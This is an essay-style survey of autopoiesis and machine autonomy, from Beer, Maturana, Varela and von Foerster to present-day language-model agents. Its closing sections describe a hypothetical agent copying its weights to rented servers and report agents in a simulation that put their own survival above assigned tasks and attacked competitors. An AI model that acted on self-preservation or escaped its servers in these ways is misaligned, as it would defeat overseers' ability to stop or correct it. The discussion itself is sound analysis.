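Beer saw institutions as nested, each tending to treat the ones it contains as allopoietic, that is, as devices that turn inputs into outputs. Someone who tries to reform his life can't fully do so, because his family insists he is still his old self. A country that tries to become socialist can't fully do so inside an international capitalist system, which was the position of Allende's Chile when Beer wrote. He thought new laws, or even a revolution, only give an institution something new to adapt to, without changing it. A hospital ordered to shorten its waiting list, for instance, may change how it counts patients and carry on as before. Beer thought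 reformers fail because they regard their own institution as a self-maintaining whole but treat the ones above and below it as allopoietic.

This is a shrewd account of many failed reforms, but the general claim is hard to test, because if an institution can change its appearance and purpose completely and still be the same institution, no reform could count as having altered it. Beer says an institution's response to a challenge is "highly predictable" to anyone who understands its autopoiesis, but he makes no specific prediction.

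Maturana's account of society starts from individual people. He had planned it as an appendix to the 1973 essay, but he and Varela never agreed on the contents, so he put his own version in the introduction to the 1980 book. He defined a social system as a group of living beings who realize their own autopoiesis through their dealings with one another. A person whose part in it doesn't involve his autopoiesis is "being used" and isn't a member. He thought that societies left to themselves drift towards totalitarianism, because the relations that become stable are those that preserve the society, whatever they do to the people in it. This warning also applies to Beer's theory, which makes each person a component of a larger living thing, even though Beer had defended the individual against the species.

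### What an institution would have to produce

In the preface, Beer asserts that institutions meet the definition of autopoiesis, but he doesn't identify the components and boundary they would have to produce. Persistence alone doesn't make a system autopoietic. A whirlpool, for example, keeps its shape while all its water changes, but it doesn't produce the water.

People are the obvious components of a hospital, but the hospital doesn't make them. They also belong to other groups and can leave. For these reasons, the sociologist Peter Hejl denies that social systems maintain themselves as organisms do, according to Whitaker's (1995) review of his work in *The Observer #10*. Actions could be the components instead, but Corsi points out in *The Concept of Autopoiesis* that an action refers to somebody's intentions, and that intentions don't explain social life.

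The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann chose communications instead. In a hospital, a referral leads to an appointment, the appointment to a diagnosis and the diagnosis to a prescription, and each makes sense only as part of the chain. This choice comes closest to self-production. But Luhmann states that communications are not living units, so he gives up Beer's conclusion that institutions are alive. He also places people outside the system, even though a person has to write the prescription.

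An institution's boundary is no easier to find. A cell makes its own definite boundary, and Poyser asks what the equivalent could be for an institution. A hospital doesn't make its own walls, so the best candidate is membership. The hospital decides whom to employ and admit, and enforces those decisions with locked doors. But a membrane physically holds a cell's molecules together, and the cell's chemistry stops without it, whereas a hospital continues to exist even though its staff go home after every shift.

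Varela raised the same objection. In a 1979 passage that Whitaker quotes, he wrote that an observer who sees a group of organisms as autopoietic is "mistaken" unless relations of production define the group. In 1981 he called it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components, and Beer was one of the writers he had in mind. He instead separated autonomy from autopoiesis. A network of interactions that regenerates itself and marks itself off from its background is autonomous through its organizational closure. Autopoiesis is the special case in which the network also produces its components.

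A parliament might count as autonomous in this sense, because its votes set the rules for later votes. Varela also allowed that observers inside an autonomous system can help specify it, as members of parliament do when they decide who may sit there. The useful part of Beer's advice to reformers still holds under Varela's distinction, since practices that sustain one another can absorb a new law whether or not the institution is alive. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and Varela added that the cells of an organism have very little autonomy, while the members of a human society have as much as possible.

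In 1994 Varela recalled that he had been sceptical of Beer's extension from the start. In the prologue that Sáez Rubilar quotes, he describes the use of autopoiesis in sociology, legal theory and family therapy as metonymic, meaning that a name has passed from one thing to a related one. He considers the usage abusive when it replaces a network of production with interactions between people, and the cell membrane with the edge of a human group. Sáez Rubilar agrees about literal applications such as Luhmann's but thinks a looser analogy can help with particular problems.

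Varela's broader category also has a weakness. Bich and Arnellos note that he also defined closure very generally, as the condition that the results of a system's actions remain within the system. For organisms, Varela (1997) required more, a circular process "whose primary effect is its own production". The general definition doesn't specify where the components come from, so it fits both a network of Ashby's machines and a parliament.

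## What makes a machine autonomous

Varela's general definition of closure is too broad to show which machines govern themselves. He and Maturana make a sharper distinction in their 1973 text, where they class living systems as machines and then list four properties that separate them from the machines people build.

### Living machines

Maturana and Varela define a machine by its organization, so neither its material nor its use can show whether it is autonomous.

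| Property | Autopoietic machine, such as a cell | Allopoietic machine, such as a car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | All changes serve to maintain its own organization | Changes serve the production of something else |
| Individuality | It actively maintains its own identity | Its identity depends on an observer |
| Boundary | Its operation produces the boundary | An observer decides where it begins and ends |
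| Inputs and outputs | It has none, and outside events only disturb it | An observer picks out its inputs and outputs |

Bacterial spores are a difficult case for autonomy, the property on which Maturana and Varela's argument mostly depends. The two hold that an autopoietic machine's defining relations vanish if production stops, yet a spore can lie almost inactive for years and then germinate. Their claim that such a machine has an individuality independent of any observer is overstated, since a parked car also stays in one piece when nobody is watching.

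Maturana had already compared living systems with computers in 1970. The Observer (1993), Whitaker's electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, quotes his view that they differ "not in the principles used for their function, but in their reference". Computers are judged by how well their operation satisfies "the desires of their maker". By this standard, a payroll program that pays everyone twice has failed, even if every circuit worked. The standard doesn't apply to a bacterium, because it has no maker.

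A machine can serve its maker and still be autopoietic. Brewers breed yeast for their beer, and the yeast still produces itself. If chemists built a living cell to make insulin, it would serve its makers and also be autonomous in the 1973 sense, which depends on how a machine is organized, whoever designed it.

### Machines that surprise people

People also call a machine autonomous when they can't predict it. In a 1993 lecture in honour of Luhmann, von Foerster distinguished *trivial machines*, which always give the same output for the same input, from *non-trivial machines*. A non-trivial machine's operation changes its internal state, so its response depends on its history. He joked that schools are "trivialization institutes", where a child who answers "green" to "two times three" learns to say "six".

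If the input and output can each be only 0 or 1, there are four trivial machines. One copies the input, one reverses it, one always gives 0 and one always gives 1. Trying each input once is enough to identify the machine.

With a second internal state, the machine needs an output for each of the four combinations of input and state, which allows 2⁴ = 16 output tables. It also needs a next state for each combination, which allows another 16 tables, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of tables. Von Foerster's formula gives 16 because it counts only the output tables.

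One of the 256 machines uses the operation XOR, which gives 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they match. Its output and its next state both equal input XOR state. If it starts in state 0, an input of 1 produces an output of 1 and moves it to state 1. A second input of 1 produces 0 and returns it to state 0. Repeating the input therefore yields 1, 0, 1, 0, which would baffle anyone who assumed the machine was trivial.

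Von Foerster listed unpredictability as a property of all non-trivial machines. He said the problem of analysing them was unsolvable in principle, but in the lecture he argued only that it would take too long. His evidence was a small machine that Ashby had built with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Graduate students sat up all night trying to work it out, and in the morning Ashby told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Such a machine actually has 4³² possible pairs of tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Nobody would have to check them one at a time, because each output rules out many candidates.

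An observer who knows that the XOR machine has at most two states can identify it with seven inputs:

| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two outputs reveal one state in which an input of 1 produces 1 and another in which it produces 0. From then on, the output for an input of 1 shows which state the machine was in, and the remaining inputs show where each state leads. After the seventh input, the observer can predict every later output.

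This works only because she knows the limit on the number of states. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that without such a limit no finite experiment is enough. As *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains, the observed behaviour may belong to a larger machine with states the experiment never reached. Another machine could match all seven outputs above and then give 0 forever. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes that the next output of any black box "can be a complete surprise".

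Even with a known limit, the work can be enormous. The computer scientist Yannakakis credits Moore with the example of a combination lock, which gives no feedback until someone enters the whole combination. With *d* possible inputs and *n* states, an observer may have to try all *dⁿ⁻¹* combinations, which is a million for ten digits and seven states. Von Foerster was therefore right about many machines seen from outside, but someone who has a machine's tables can predict what it will do.

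He also found that a loop can make a machine easier to predict. If the XOR machine receives each output as its next input, a first input of 1 produces 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The machine has settled into an eigenbehaviour, and an observer can predict its output without knowing the tables.

Whether a machine can surprise an observer doesn't show whether it is organizationally closed. The XOR machine and the combination lock can both be surprising, but they make none of their own parts. Baker's yeast makes its own enzymes and membranes, yet it is predictable enough for bakers to schedule their work around it.

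### A cell on a grid

In a 1974 paper, Varela and colleagues tested autopoiesis with a computer model, a two-dimensional grid with three kinds of particle: substrate, catalyst and link. When two substrate particles meet near a catalyst, they combine into a link. Links can bond into chains, and a chain may close into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through this membrane, but the catalyst and the links cannot. Links also decay back into substrate, which leaves gaps. New links form inside the ring and drift into the gaps, so the membrane encloses the process that repairs it.

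Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, announced in The Observer in 1993 that he and a student would revisit this simulation. He had become dissatisfied with artificial-life programs whose creatures reproduced without first producing themselves. In 1997, he and Varela published their reimplementation and reported that the rules printed in 1974 were incomplete. Under those rules, new links inside the ring tended to bond with one another, which left too few free to make repairs. The original program had another rule that stopped free links from bonding beside an intact stretch of chain, so they stayed mobile until they reached a gap. The original program did repair its ring, but for 23 years readers who followed the published description couldn't reliably reproduce this.

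Even with the extra rule, the simulated cell falls short of the 1973 definition because the network produces its links but not its catalyst. Rubin and colleagues object that the essential catalysts came from outside the system. A programmer could add a reaction that makes catalysts, but that would raise the question of whether a pattern of data can produce anything.

The definition requires a unit "in the space in which they (the components) exist", which seems to allow a grid as well as a test tube. A living cell doesn't maintain the laws of chemistry, and the update rules are the grid's equivalent of those laws. This is a reply to the objection that the computer carries out the whole process, updating the particles in the same way whether or not the membrane holds.

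*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* recounts a different objection from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He held that what produces each component of an organism lies inside the system, whereas for a machine, including a running program, it lies outside. This fits the program well, since a programmer wrote it, but less clearly fits the ring, whose links come from reactions within it.

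Varela's view of artificial systems changed. In 1979 he wrote that if the theory was right, people could make autopoietic systems "at will", and that whether they should was an ethical question. His broader definition of autonomy that year no longer required the physical production of components. He and Thompson, with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, later illustrated the enactive approach with Rodney Brooks's robots, which respond directly to their surroundings instead of using an internal model. Yet according to *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007), a paper Varela published in 1997, the year of the reimplementation, puts him among those who deny that anything computational can be autopoietic.

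The two positions differ over whether autonomy needs a physical body, and the simulation can't settle that. At most, a completed version of the model would be autonomous on its grid, while the computer running it would still be allopoietic.

### Two senses of autonomy

Froese and colleagues wrote their review because researchers in artificial life were using "autonomy" to mean different things. *Behavioural autonomy* is the ability to perform tasks without moment-to-moment human direction. It comes in degrees, and a designer can supply the system's identity and goals. *Constitutive autonomy* means that the system produces and maintains its own identity through organizational closure. Varela treated autopoiesis as all or nothing. Others, such as the philosopher Mark Bickhard, allow degrees, depending on how much a system contributes to its own persistence.

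Engineers have used the behavioural sense of autonomy so loosely that it covers a remotely controlled Mars rover, and one author's definition of an autonomous agent includes thermostats. The constitutive sense is more precise but excludes nearly everything engineers build. Froese and colleagues concluded in 2007 that artificial agents had gained behavioural autonomy since the early 1990s, while most research ignored how a system could create its own identity.

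AI agents have since widened this gap. *OpenLife* (2026) describes coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as systems that plan, use software tools and carry out long, multi-step tasks. Suppose a company leaves one running for four days to move its billing system to a new database. The agent writes a plan to a file, changes the code, runs tests and revises the plan when a test fails. On the third day it discovers that an old report depends on the original database, and it rewrites the report too. Its behavioural autonomy is high because it has found and solved a problem nobody told it about.

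The answer is different for constitutive autonomy. Engineers can draw the agent's boundary around the language model, the trained network that generates its text and decisions. They can also include the program that runs the model, the agent's notes or the code it is editing. Maturana and Varela held that when feedback passes through a machine's surroundings, the loop belongs to a larger machine that includes those surroundings. Here, that means the company's code and tests. The agent did not produce the boundary or most of the parts.

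The agent's notes are the best candidate for self-production, because they guide its actions, which in turn rewrite the notes. But the notes and the actions both depend on the model's weights, numbers fixed during training that the notes don't produce. The company could also stop the agent overnight and restart it in the morning with everything intact.

An agent that earned money, rented servers and copied its weights to them would be a harder case. It would depend on factories for its chips, much as animals depend on food they don't make, but an animal turns food into its own tissue, whereas this agent would get its hardware ready-made. On Varela's all-or-nothing view, it would not be autopoietic. On Bickhard's graded view, it would have some constitutive autonomy, because it would be working to keep itself in existence.

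### Language models and closure

Rubin and colleagues argue that current language models are *heteronomous*, meaning that something outside them sets the terms on which they operate. They acknowledge that recent systems are more circular than earlier ones: a model can adapt within a conversation, memory carries information from one session to the next, and an agent's actions change what it observes. But because people specify the objectives and training procedures and provide the computers and energy, they call these circular features "engineered approximations of closure".

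Some items on their list prove little, since organisms also take energy from outside and a cell with a designer could still produce itself. Their stronger point is that these systems' feedback loops don't regenerate the conditions that make the loops possible. This is true of the billing agent, whose loop of testing and revising never produces the model or the computer it depends on.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) reaches a similar verdict using different criteria. It requires a body, participation in language and *precariousness*, which means that the system's continuation is uncertain and matters to it. According to its survey, persistent personal agents meet only the language criterion, while "homeostatic agents" have a body and precariousness but don't take part in language. The paper treats all three as conditions that engineers could build into a machine, so its verdict applies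 only to existing designs.

Rubin and colleagues also defend a more disputed thesis, which goes back to Rosen, that no algorithm can fully capture organizational closure. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable model of the kind of closure Rosen had described. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model is computable only if a computation doesn't have to finish. If it must finish, they say, the model runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

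This reply is weak. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular system is beyond analysis. Ordinary computers also run processes with no built-in end, such as operating systems, and compute each step without difficulty. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* reports a simulation of Rosen's model that sometimes reached a steady state and sometimes died out. Rubin and colleagues could accept this result, since they deny only that simulation captures everything about closure. They call their conclusions provisional.

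The case against constitutive autonomy in language models doesn't depend on the thesis that closure isn't computable. The billing agent doesn't produce its own weights or hardware, even if closure is entirely computable. If closure isn't computable, that would be another reason to deny that software is autonomous.

### Agency without self-production

Many researchers would consider the constitutive test too strict. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes views ranging from strict theories, which tie autonomy to metabolism, to functionalist ones, which define it only by what a mechanism does. Intermediate accounts allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes an approach that identifies agency with robust pursuit of goals or with adaptive self-stabilization, and traces this approach to Ashby. The billing agent qualifies easily if agency means pursuing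 a goal despite obstacles.

This approach helps people predict what such an agent will do. Someone who knows it is trying to complete the move can expect it to look for another route when one fails. The weakness is that an observer can find a goal in almost anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, and someone could say that 20 °C is its goal.

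The paper comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. It breaks agency into four properties and argues that judging each one requires a prior choice:

- The boundary of an agent can vary. For a person using a stick, it may include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables an analyst puts in the causal model.
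- The same behaviour fits many goals, so the analyst needs a further principle, such as simplicity, to select one.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change of output is enough, and as non-adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call the set of choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency depends on one. This closely resembles the claim that an observer sets an allopoietic machine's boundary and purpose. The researchers cite neither Varela nor von Foerster, but the parallel isn't fully independent, because they took their four properties largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who work in Varela's enactive tradition.

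Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument shows that analysts can choose between frames, but calling these choices arbitrary goes too far. A causal model that omits the billing agent's language model will predict the agent's behaviour badly, which is a good reason to reject that frame. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to select frames.

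### Control and safety

A machine that lacks constitutive autonomy can still be dangerous. An AI system that only follows external specifications is not necessarily under anyone's control, because the company that specifies its goal may describe it badly, and the system may pursue it by means nobody expected. Moore's theorem also limits what testing can establish. A modern agent has far too many possible states for anyone to try them all, so good behaviour in a thousand tests doesn't rule out bad behaviour in the next one.

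An agent also doesn't have to produce itself to act as if its survival mattered. *OpenLife* describes work by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), who put agents based on language models in a simulated world with scarce resources. Some agents put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. People can stop an agent that depends on outside hardware by cutting off its servers, but this helps only if they notice the problem before the agent has done the damage.
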